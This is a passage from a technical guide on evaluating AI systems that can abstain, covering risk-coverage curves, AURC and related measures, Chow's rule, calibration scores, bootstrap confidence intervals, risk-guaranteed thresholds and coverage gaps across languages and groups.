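Pairing each of A's 5 correct answers with each of its 5 wrong ones gives 25 pairs. The correct answer ranks higher in 19 of them, so A's AUROC is 0.760. B's 7 correct and 3 wrong answers give 21 pairs, and the correct answer ranks higher in 16 of them, so B's AUROC is 0.762.

The formula gives 0.185 for A and 0.095 for B, slightly less than the sums above, because the sums use the wrong-answer rate at the end of each step and the formula uses the midpoint. The difference equals the error rate divided by 2N, which is 0.025 for A and 0.015 for B. With 1,000 questions, it is at most 0.0005.

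When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. They consider AURC's weighting of confident errors excessive, but it reflects what a user experiences at low coverage, where one wrong answer can be a large share of the few answers given. AUGRC can give these errors too little weight. The wrong-answer rate can't exceed 10% at 10% coverage, so AUGRC is not very informative about a system that will answer only its easiest questions.

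### Measuring the ranking alone

The AUROCs of A and B are almost the same, although B makes fewer errors and is at least as good at every coverage. AUROC doesn't reflect B's advantage because it measures only how well a score separates a system's own right answers from its wrong ones. Estienne and colleagues argue that AUROC shouldn't be used to compare systems that give different answers, because each system has its own set of right and wrong answers to separate. They liken this to testing the two systems on different datasets.

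*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* introduced excess AURC to judge the confidence score separately from the answers. It subtracts the area under the perfect-ordering curve, so a perfect score has an excess of zero. For a large test with error rate r, the area to subtract is approximately

r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r).

The approximation is close for 10,000 images (0.04800, compared with an exact sum of 0.04802) but poor for ten questions, so the table below uses exact sums.

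| Measure | A | B | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.306 | 0.139 | lower |
| Area for a perfect ordering | 0.177 | 0.065 | lower |
| Excess AURC | 0.129 | 0.075 | lower |
| Normalized AURC | 0.40 | 0.32 | lower |
| AUGRC | 0.21 | 0.11 | lower |
| AUROC | 0.760 | 0.762 | higher |

Excess AURC makes B's confidence score look much better than A's, although the two separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) explains that the excess still depends heavily on a system's error rate, and proposes dividing the excess by that of a random score. The result, normalized AURC, is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. A and B are closer on this measure, but it still gives extra weight to confident errors.

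AURC and AUGRC can both use severity-weighted losses instead of 0/1 errors. If the question that B gets wrong and A gets right has a weight of 10, B's AURC rises from 0.139 to 0.90, while A's stays at 0.306. AUROC doesn't change, because it treats all wrong answers the same.

### Putting a price on abstention

An area doesn't require anyone to say how bad an abstention is. If the evaluator can put a number on it, a direct calculation becomes possible. Let γ be the abstention cost, on the same scale as the errors. The total cost per question is then

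total cost = risk × coverage + γ × (1 − coverage).

The first term is the loss per question, and the second is the cost of the withheld answers. The table uses a cost of 1 for an error and 0.25 for an abstention.

| Coverage | A: errors | A: total cost | B: errors | B: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
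| 90% | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.30 | 0.325 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

B has its lowest cost, 0.15, at 40% coverage, and A has its lowest, 0.20, at 20%. This comparison assigns the same cost to each abstention for both systems but lets each system use the coverage that suits it, whereas a matched comparison holds both to the same coverage.

At their natural answer rates, A answers 40% of the questions and B answers 90%, so their costs are 0.25 and 0.325. Both results are poor, since a program that never answered would also have a cost of 0.25. But B's operator could cut its cost by more than half by raising the threshold, while A's operator could cut its cost by only a fifth.

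### Chow's rule

The penalties for separate questions add up, so a system can decide each question on its own. It incurs the answer's expected loss if it answers and γ if it abstains, so it should answer when the expected loss is below γ and abstain when it is above. If the two are equal, either choice is equally good. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied character-reading machines.

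With an error cost of 1 and an abstention cost of 0.25, a system should answer if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. The threshold is the same on a test that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error. If an error has a severity weight of 10 and the abstention cost is still 0.25, the threshold rises to 97.5%.

Abstention must cost less than a blind guess, or a system would have no reason to abstain. If a question has K possible answers and all errors cost 1, choosing the most probable answer has an expected cost of at most 1 − 1/K. Estienne and colleagues therefore ignore abstention costs above that level, which is 0.5 for a yes/no question. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that most research treats the abstention cost as constant, although it may vary. For example, one more referral to a clinic probably costs more when the waiting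 list is long.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, apply the same reasoning when correct answers also earn something. A correct answer earns 1, an error loses L, and refusing a question that has an answer loses C. A model with a chance p of being right should answer when

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

The paper sets C, the penalty for abstaining, at 2. To justify answering, the model then needs a 73% chance of being right if the penalty for an error is 10, and a 97% chance if it is 100.

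### Finding the cheapest point on the curve

Chow's rule also gives the best point on a curve of loss per question against coverage, which is where the slope equals the abstention cost, γ. When an operator raises coverage slightly, each added answer brings some expected loss but avoids an abstention cost of γ. Raising coverage therefore lowers the total of losses and abstention costs as long as the expected loss of the added answers averages less than γ. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) derives this condition from Chow's 1970 paper. The condition doesn't apply to the risk–coverage curve, whose slope doesn't directly give the loss of the added answers.

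A curve for ten questions has corners instead of a smooth slope. B's loss per question is zero up to 40% coverage, then rises with an average slope of 1/3 up to 70% and 2/3 from 70% to 100%. B should therefore answer 40% of the questions if γ is below 1/3, 70% if γ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and all of them if γ is above 2/3. A should answer 20% if γ is below 1/2, and 80% if γ is between 1/2 and 1.

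| Abstention cost | A: best coverage | A: total cost | B: best coverage | B: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20% | 0.08 | 40% | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.20 | 40% | 0.15 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 0.32 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 0.42 | 70% | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.46 | 100% | 0.30 |

B has the lower cost in every row because its loss per question is never above A's at the same coverage. When one curve is never above the other, the evaluator can choose between the systems without knowing γ. When the curves cross, the choice may depend on γ.

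Real curves zigzag, so several points can have roughly the right slope. It is safer to calculate the total cost at every coverage and choose the coverage where it is lowest. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* notes that an operator who keeps the curve can quickly find a new threshold if the abstention cost changes.

Some operators have a limit on risk or a minimum coverage instead of an abstention cost. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy in all three cases is to answer when the expected loss is below a threshold, choosing at random whether to answer at the threshold if necessary. Only the threshold differs. A fixed coverage therefore implies a range of abstention costs. If B's operator can review exactly 30% of the questions by hand, B's best policy is the same as for an abstention cost between 1/3 and 2/3. Lei and colleagues justify their refusal cost as the one implied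 by a limited budget for handling follow-up requests.

UtilityAUC combines costs with the area under a curve. It averages a model's utility over all coverages and rescales the result from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). Among 20 models, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score, 0.823. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.730, although it correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 62% for Gemini.

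However, for half of the 15,000 questions, the correct response is to refuse, for instance because the question rests on a false premise. Gemini refused 92% of those and GPT-5.6 Sol 62%. The only confidence score in this comparison was whether the model answered, so the result mostly reflects how well the models recognized such questions and gives little evidence of how well they rank their own answers.

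### Confidence as a probability

Like the curve, AURC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Estienne and colleagues see this as a major flaw, because a user who applies Chow's rule needs scores that can be read as probabilities. Suppose again that B's scores run from 0.99 down to 0.90. With an abstention cost of 0.25, a user who takes them as probabilities will accept every answer. Subtracting 0.245 from each score makes the average match B's 70% accuracy, but it also lowers the highest score to 0.745, so the same user will reject every answer. B's AURC is 0.139 in both cases, and in both the user's cost is well above the best possible 0.15.

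| B's scores | AURC | Coverage under Chow's rule | Total cost | Behavioral Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.139 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Lowered by 0.245 | 0.139 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The last column shows a measure from Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*. The Behavioral Alignment Score imagines users who each require a different level of confidence t, spread evenly from 0 to 1. A user accepts an answer if its stated confidence s is at least t. A correct answer then earns 1 and an error loses t / (1 − t), while an abstention scores 0. Averaged over all the users, an answer scores

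s if it is correct, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

Higher scores are better, and a model that always reports zero confidence scores 0. An error stated with 50% confidence scores −0.19, one with 90% confidence scores −1.40, and one with 99% confidence scores −3.62. The penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. On average, a model scores best by reporting its true chance of being right.

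Wu and colleagues asked 12 language models to state their confidence in each answer as a number. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same accuracy (19% and 20%) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74). Llama's Behavioral Alignment Score was lower, at −2.97 compared with −1.26, because it stated near-certainty in more of its wrong answers. Both scores are negative, which means that a user who trusted either model's stated confidence would have done worse, on average, than one who ignored the model.

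Estienne and colleagues propose an alternative family of measures called ECUAS. It assumes that users follow Chow's rule using the stated chance of error, u = 1 − s, and averages their total cost over all abstention costs γ, with each γ weighted in proportion to γⁿ⁻¹. When n is 0, low abstention costs dominate, so this setting suits applications where errors are far worse than abstentions. When n is very large, ECUAS approaches the plain error rate.

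The two proposals, published in April and May 2026, are closely related. For open-ended questions where every error has a loss of 1, ECUAS with n = 0 assigns a loss of u to a correct answer and u − ln u to a wrong one, which equals one minus the Behavioral Alignment Score. With n = 1, ECUAS is the error rate plus the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

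Estienne and colleagues show how far these measures can differ from AURC. They recalibrated VGG19, an overconfident image classifier, on the CIFAR-100 photographs. Its ECUAS with n = 0 fell from 0.97 to 0.50, where a score of 1 is no better than always predicting from the class frequencies. Its AURC worsened slightly, from 0.082 to 0.092.

ECUAS still requires choosing how to average. On CIFAR-10, before recalibration, the smaller network ResNet20 scored better than VGG19 with n = 0 and worse with n = 1.

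### Refitting the threshold

The main reply to this criticism is that an operator doesn't have to treat the scores as probabilities. With a set of graded answers, the operator can try every threshold and keep the one with the lowest cost. If B's ten answers were typical, a threshold just above 0.95 would accept the first four and reduce the cost to 0.15, even if the scores were misleading as probabilities. This operator needs the scores only to rank the answers. Estienne and colleagues accept that their measures may not suit users who set the threshold from data and don't need interpretable scores.

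The results in *BAS* partly support the reply. Wu and colleagues used graded answers to recalibrate five models' confidence on SimpleQA, which left each model's answers ranked in essentially the same order. Llama's score rose from −2.97 to 0.02, and all five models ended up between 0.00 and 0.03, so poor calibration had caused nearly all of the large negative scores. But a model that never answers also scores about zero. Llama's AURC of 0.75 was only slightly below its error rate of 81%, so even after recalibration its confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

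Refitting also requires graded answers to questions like the ones the system will face. A company can collect them, but a person who reads "95% sure" in a chat window usually can't. A single refitted threshold isn't enough when the stakes vary from question to question, because Chow's rule requires a different confidence level for each. AURC is a reasonable measure for operators who will tune one threshold themselves, but ECUAS or the Behavioral Alignment Score is more informative for users who act directly on stated confidence.

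### AURC as a training target

Developers have begun to train language models on AURC directly. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues rank a batch of 1,536 sampled answers by stated confidence and give each answer its AURC weight as a reward, positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. AURC alone would only penalize errors, so the positive rewards let the model learn from correct answers too.

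Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On similar questions, its AURC was 0.44 after AURC training, 0.51 after training for accuracy and calibration together, and 0.56 after training for accuracy alone. But AURC training led to worse calibration, with a typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy of 24 percentage points, compared with 5 points after training that included calibration.

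A better area under the curve doesn't guarantee a useful operating point. Luo and colleagues tested the HotPotQA-trained models on 1,273 medical exam questions, with thresholds meant to give at least 75% accuracy. The AURC-trained model got 78.9% right (30 of 38) at 3.0% coverage, and the one trained for calibration got 72.2% right (13 of 18) at 1.4% coverage. Both models abstained on at least 97% of the questions, and they answered too few to show a reliable difference in accuracy.

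### Choosing what to report

An area is most useful in research on confidence scores, where nobody yet knows who will use the system or at what coverage. It should be reported with its formula and a few points from the curve. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a study of small language models, reports AURC together with accuracy at 50% and 80% coverage. AUROC is a fair way to compare how well two scores sort the same answers. If the answers differ, the evaluator needs a measure that also reflects accuracy.

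Comparing risk at matched coverage is useful to an operator who must meet a fixed coverage, or to a developer checking whether a new system has improved or just abstains more often.

Total cost is the most direct guide to a purchase or a deployment, provided that somebody can put errors and abstentions on one scale. Franc and colleagues note that this is difficult when the two have different units, such as patients harmed and hours of staff time. An evaluator who can't settle on a price can report the price at which the decision changes. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) uses the same kind of cost to compare two operating points. If their wrong-answer rates are W₁ and W₂ and their coverages are c₁ and c₂, they cost the same when

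γ = (W₂ − W₁) / (c₂ − c₁).

On OpenAI's SimpleQA test, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the questions and got 26% of all questions wrong, while o4-mini answered 99% and got 75% wrong. As shipped, the two models have equal loss if an abstention is (75 − 26) / (99 − 48), or 0.96, times as bad as a wrong answer. If an abstention is less bad than that, gpt-5-thinking-mini has the lower loss.

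## Sampling error, moving thresholds and mixed question sets

Evaluators calculate risks, areas under curves and losses from a finite set of questions. Another set of the same kind would give somewhat different figures, so a small difference between two systems may be due to chance. A comparison can also mislead because a threshold gives different results on new questions, or because an overall figure hides large differences between groups of questions.

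### The noisy left end

At coverage c, a test of N questions leaves only k = cN answers for estimating the risk r. The 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / k).

The table applies this to a test of 1,000 questions and a risk of 10%. The last column gives the highest true risk that is plausible if the system makes no errors.

| Coverage | Answers | Margin at 10% risk | Plausible risk after no errors |
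|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | ±2.6 points | 0.6% |
| 20% | 200 | ±4.2 points | 1.5% |
| 10% | 100 | ±5.9 points | 3.0% |
| 5% | 50 | ±8.3 points | 5.8% |

A system with a true risk of 5.8% would get 50 answers in a row right about 5% of the time, since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives nearly the same upper limit on the risk, 6%. A curve that starts with 50 correct answers therefore doesn't show that the system is nearly perfect at 5% coverage.

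The margin formula is rough when errors are few. For 5 errors in 50 answers, it gives an error rate range of 2% to 18%, while an exact calculation gives 3% to 22%. The formula also assumes a fixed cutoff, but the score at which coverage reaches 50% would change with a new set of questions. If 30% of the answers near the cutoff are wrong, this variation widens the margin at 50% coverage from ±2.6 to ±2.9 points.

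Coverage at a fixed risk can be even noisier, because one or two errors can determine whether a curve stays within the risk limit. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* used 150 requests per language and estimated that gpt-6-luna could answer 63% of Spanish requests at 5% risk, with a 95% interval from 9% to 77%.

### The paired bootstrap

When two systems answer the same questions, an evaluator can estimate the uncertainty in their difference by resampling the questions:

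1. Draw N questions at random from the test with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take both systems' answers and confidence scores for the questions drawn.
3. Sort each system's answers again, keep the k most confident (with ties broken at random), and calculate the difference in risk.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

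Sorting again in step 3 lets the cutoff move, as it would on a new test. Keeping both systems' answers together in step 2 removes the noise they share from the comparison, because a draw with many hard questions raises both systems' risks.

The gain from pairing is easiest to calculate at full coverage. Suppose one system gets 120 of 1,000 questions wrong, the other gets 100 wrong, and 80 of the questions they miss are the same. The difference is 2 points. If the systems had answered separate sets of questions, the margin would be ±2.7 points and the difference could easily be due to chance. With pairing, only the 60 questions that exactly one system got wrong matter, and the margin shrinks to ±1.5 points. At lower coverage the systems answer partly different questions, so pairing usually helps less.

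A bootstrap can't produce errors or successes that the test didn't contain. For Russian and Urdu sentence pairs, gpt-6-luna's coverage at 10% risk was zero in the sample and in every resample, so the interval ran from 0% to 0%. The true coverage could still be above zero. When a system makes no errors, an exact interval is safer.

The method also leaves out variation between runs. When the researchers sent gpt-6-luna the same requests on another day, it made the same choice to answer or withhold on 93.8% of them.

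### Bands for whole curves

Joining the 95% intervals for each coverage produces a band that is too narrow for the whole curve, because the true curve could fall outside the band at any coverage. A simultaneous 95% band is wider and contains the entire true curve in about 95% of tests.

The bootstrap can also produce a 95% confidence band for the whole curve. At each coverage, the evaluator calculates the standard deviation of the resampled differences. For each resample, they then find the largest departure from the observed difference anywhere on the curve, measured in those standard deviations. The band at each coverage is the observed difference plus or minus q standard deviations, where q is the 95th percentile of these largest departures.

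*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* uses this construction to compare 50 languages with English. For differences in coverage, q was 3.18, compared with 1.96 for a single interval. Along a curve, q should be smaller for the same number of points, since neighboring points share most of their answers. The band can reasonably start at about 10% coverage, where there are enough answers to estimate a standard deviation.

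To claim that two curves cross, an evaluator needs a confidence band for their difference that lies above zero in one region and below zero in another. If the evaluator chose three coverages in advance and makes no claims about other coverages, three 98.3% confidence intervals are enough.

### Questions that come in clusters

The ordinary bootstrap treats results as independent, but results from twenty questions about one patient's scan, or from three runs on the same question, are not. In these cases, the evaluator should resample whole patients or whole questions, including all the results for each one drawn.

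The sleep recordings in *COVER* contain 42,308 half-minute segments but come from only 20 people. One of its comparisons is between a score trained to predict errors and a score that blends the probabilities of two models. Both scores accepted 20,639 segments in total and the same number from any given person. The accepted segments included 867 errors with the first score and 1,031 with the second, a difference of 0.79 percentage points in error rate. If the segments were independent, the interval for this difference would run from roughly 0.4 to 1.2 points. Resampling people gives an interval of 0.02 to 2.08. One person accounts for 107 of the 164 errors avoided, so the advantage might be much smaller in another group of 20.

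A result that looks clear can become uncertain once clustering is taken into account. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) ran AI code reviewers three times on each of eight pieces of code with a planted defect. One setup found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance with probability 0.017. Treating each piece of code as one unit raises the probability to 0.0625. The extra runs added little because the three usually agreed. In 21 of 32 combinations of setup and code, all three found the defect or all three missed it. Eight pieces of code is a very small sample, and more runs on the same eight wouldn't help much.

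### When one severe error decides the result

Severity weights make the sampling problem worse. For example, two equally good systems might each give 500 answers and make about 50 minor errors of weight 1 and, on average, one severe error of weight 100.

| Severe errors in the test | Chance | Loss per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.30 |
| 2 or more | 26% | 0.50 or more |

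The two systems will make different numbers of severe errors about 69% of the time. Each severe error adds 0.20 to the loss per answer, twice as much as all the minor errors together. Most tests would therefore show a large difference between two systems that are really the same.

An evaluator can check for this by calculating the effective number of errors,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

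For 50 minor errors and one severe one, this is 150² / 10,050, or about 2.2. The 51 errors determine the loss about as precisely as two equally weighted errors would.

Any given question is missing from about 37% of bootstrap resamples. If one severe error decides the order of two systems, the order will change in many resamples, and the interval will be suitably wide. A system that made no severe errors is harder to handle, because none of its resamples will contain one. Its interval will look narrow, but 500 answers without a severe error are still consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6%. At a weight of 100, that rate would add 0.6 to the loss per answer.

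Severity-weighted comparisons need many more questions than unweighted comparisons, especially high-stakes questions. A test can include a larger share of high-stakes questions than users would ask, as long as the evaluator scales down their contribution to compensate. Recalculating the losses without the most severe error shows whether the ranking of the systems depends on it.

### Ranking a batch or fixing a threshold

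Once a test is finished, an evaluator can rank all the answers and take exactly the top half. A system in use must decide on each question as it arrives, so its operator has to fix a threshold in advance. Both coverage and risk can then differ from what the operator intended.

Lee chose thresholds that accepted at least 85% of 362 tuning queries about missing database facts. On 1,105 test queries, average coverage ranged from 83.7% to 85.8%, depending on the confidence score. These differences from 85% are within sampling error, which has a 95% margin of about ±4 points for samples of these sizes.

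Even so, the small drift complicates comparisons. Adding counts of related training examples to one of Lee's scores lowered risk from 50.2% to 49.4%, but also lowered coverage from 85.8% to 85.1%. If the original score had reached the lower coverage by withholding only wrong answers, its risk would have been 49.8%. So on this test, the counts lowered risk at the same coverage by at least 0.4 percentage points.

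Drift can be larger when the questions or the inputs change. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions about videos. The same threshold on the model's stated confidence gave 63.7% coverage with up to 18 frames per video and 53.7% with six frames, at about 9% risk in both cases. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence reacts too little to missing information, since its median stayed at 0.9. For an operator, this is a fairly mild failure because coverage fell but the error rate stayed about the same.

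#### Missed error targets

An operator may choose the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate within 5% on a tuning set. Since that leaves no margin for chance, the true risk will often be above 5%. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* tested this method with 500 tuning requests per language. On another 500 requests, the average risk was 5.1% to 5.2%, and about half of all thresholds had a risk above 5%.

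In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps between the target and the risk on new questions. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and medical questions, choosing thresholds for error targets between 5% and 30%. With semantic entropy as the score, the average gap was 8 percentage points on TriviaQA, 11 on the biomedical set BioASQ and 41 on MedicalQA. With token probabilities, the gaps were 19, 28 and 55 points.

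Phillips and colleagues blame confident errors. On many TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer in every sample, whether right or wrong, so semantic entropy couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They therefore combined the scores with a probe. Their detailed results are mixed. Across 12 pairings of a model and a question set, the probe narrowed the gap in 8 when combined with token probabilities, but in only 5 when combined with semantic entropy.

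Some of these gaps don't represent wrong answers given to users, because when a threshold accepted nothing, the calculation used the model's overall error rate as its risk. On MedicalQA, Gemma 3 4B got about 83% of the questions wrong, and six of its seven scores had an identical gap of 65.7 points, which suggests that the thresholds withheld every answer. Each threshold was also set on only about 150 questions and tested on another 150. At 20% coverage that leaves 30 answers, so even a threshold with a true risk of exactly 5% would often appear to miss by several points.

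### Thresholds with a guaranteed risk limit

A guaranteed threshold, like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, leaves a margin for sampling error. Learn-then-Test, one way to find such a threshold, checks each candidate on graded answers. If a candidate accepts n answers with e errors, the operator calculates how likely e or fewer errors would be if the true risk were 5%. The candidate passes only if that probability is at most 10%.

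Showing with 90% confidence that a threshold's true risk is at most 5% takes 45 accepted answers if none are wrong, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.10. If one is wrong, it takes 77. Trying 50 thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, and a simple correction for this raises the requirement to 122 answers without an error. Alternatively, the operator can start with the strictest threshold, work downward and stop at the first failure, which needs no correction. With either method, there is at least a 90% chance that the chosen threshold's true risk is at most 5%. If no threshold passes, the system answers nothing.

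*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* applied the stepwise version to three commercial models. The table shows how often that version found a passing threshold across languages and random selections of graded requests.

| Graded requests per language | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
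| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

A guarantee can cost a lot of coverage, then, unless the operator can afford several hundred graded answers for each group.

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, propose a looser rule. It accepts the largest number of answers for which

(errors + 1) / answers ≤ risk limit.

At a 5% limit, 20 correct answers in a row are enough. The theorem guarantees that accepted answers will be wrong at most 5% of the time on average over many tuning sets, which is weaker than a guarantee for the particular threshold in use. It assumes only that tuning and new questions are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order.

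That assumption isn't enough. If the score is useless and each answer has a 6% chance of being wrong, no threshold can bring the risk down to 5%. But in 29% of tuning sets, the 20 most confident answers will all be right (0.94²⁰ = 0.29), so the rule will accept some answers, and 6% of the answers it accepts will be wrong. Risk did stay within the limit in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and the excess in this example is small, but an operator who needs a firm guarantee should prefer the stricter test.

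Every such guarantee also depends on future questions resembling the graded ones. Kwon reports that Kotte tested thresholds on a different dataset from the one used to set them, and that the thresholds failed to meet the error target in 14 of 16 cases.

Clustering also matters when setting thresholds. *COVER* set each threshold on recordings from four people, which contain thousands of segments. With a sample of four people, one conservative formula for guaranteeing a limit on risk for new people gives an upper limit of 100%, even if the software made no errors. Under that formula, a 5% limit would require about 1,500 people and no errors.

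### Different groups, one threshold

A limit on overall risk may not hold within each group. In October 2026, *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* tested three models on 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages, using a single confidence threshold of 0.9. Gpt-6-luna answered 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. Risk was at most 8.2% for any model and language, so the main disadvantage for speakers of other languages was lower coverage.

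Lower accuracy explains only part of this. Among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, it was 9 to 12 points more likely to withhold the answer in the other language. That gap fell to about 1 point when the requests were first translated into English. Even with a separate threshold for 5% risk in each language, coverage was 17 to 19 points higher in English than in the average language.

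On the sentence pairs of XNLI, risk differed too. The table shows four of its 15 languages, with 300 pairs each.

| Language | Coverage at threshold 0.9 | Risk at threshold 0.9 | Risk at 50% coverage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68% | 11% | 8% (4–12%) |
| Bulgarian | 61% | 15% | 8% (4–14%) |
| Swahili | 56% | 28% | 27% (20–34%) |
| Urdu | 47% | 29% | 29% (22–37%) |

When coverage is matched within each language, Bulgarian looks as good as English, but Urdu answers are still more than three times as likely as English ones to be wrong. At 50% coverage, 13 of the 14 non-English languages had a detectably higher risk than English. A single curve for all 15 languages would hide these differences.

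#### Pooling or matching within groups

An evaluator can rank all the answers together by confidence and keep the top half, or keep the most confident half of each question set and average the sets' risks. *Safety-Flag* did both for its seven question sets.

| Model | Risk at 50% coverage, pooled | Risk at 50% coverage, within each set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.4% | 7.4% |
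| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 24.7% | 19.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2% | 29.9% |

OLMo-2-7B does 5 points better when each question set has its own cutoff, probably because the same confidence score corresponds to different accuracy in different sets. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 45 points on the BeaverTails set and 4 points on Aegis. Ranking all the answers together would then accept too many of its confident but wrong BeaverTails answers.

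The 2.3-point gap between Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B within question sets may be due to chance. Each risk is estimated from about 700 answers, so the margin of error for the difference is about ±2.9 points in an unpaired comparison.

Pooled figures suit an operator who will apply one threshold to a mixture of questions like the test's. Within-group figures are better for an operator who must serve every group or whose mixture will differ. The choice can determine whether a score seems to work. In one of Lee's tests, a simple score for database facts had a pooled AUROC of 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, but averaged 0.55 when each type of fact counted equally.

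#### Weighting people equally

*COVER* weights sleepers equally, which is different from averaging their risks. In the earlier example, the two sleepers' risks are 5% and 20%, so the plain average is 12.5%. The weighted risk is only 7.7% because the software accepts a much smaller share of the second sleeper's segments.

The weighting made almost no difference. The refined version of the study's score had a risk of 4.5% with equal weights and 4.6% with all segments pooled.

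Grouping by sleep stage revealed far more. The software correctly labelled only 19 of the 288 accepted segments from N1, a light stage of sleep. N1 accounted for 1.3% of the accepted segments and 27% of their errors. An operator can't set a separate threshold for N1, since nobody knows the true stage in advance, but a doctor interested in N1 would need to know about the low accuracy.

### Questions with no right answer

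Some questions have no correct answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise. A perfect system would decline all of them. If an evaluator mixes them with ordinary questions, matched coverage can require a system to make mistakes. In a test with 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions, a system must answer at least 10 unanswerable ones to reach 90% coverage, so its risk is at least 11%.

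Even at a coverage that every system can reach, the mixture combines two different abilities. Here are two systems that each answer 60 questions from this test:

| Result | System V | System W |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: wrong ÷ answered | 6 ÷ 60 (10%) | 3 ÷ 50 (6%) |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Overall risk at 60% coverage | 10% | 22% |

W has the lower risk on answerable questions, though at lower coverage. But it also answers half of the unanswerable ones, so its overall risk depends heavily on how many of those the test includes. If there were 40 unanswerable questions instead of 20, W's risk would rise to about 33% with no change to the system or its threshold.

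It is clearer to draw the curve for answerable questions only and to report separately the share of unanswerable ones each system declines at the same threshold. Readers need both, because a system that never answers would decline every unanswerable question.

### What a comparison should report

- The number of questions, where they came from, and how the evaluator counted invalid replies.
- Each system's natural answer rate, and the coverages chosen for the comparison, with a note of when the evaluator chose them.
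- Whether the coverage comes from ranking the finished test or from a threshold fixed on other data. For a fixed threshold, the coverage and risk on new questions.
- The number of answers and errors at each chosen coverage, alongside the whole curve.
- An interval for the difference between the systems, and whether it comes from resampling questions, people or some other unit.
- For severity-weighted results, the weights, the number of errors at each level, and the result without the heaviest error.
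- Coverage and risk for each important group.
- The share of unanswerable questions that each system declined.
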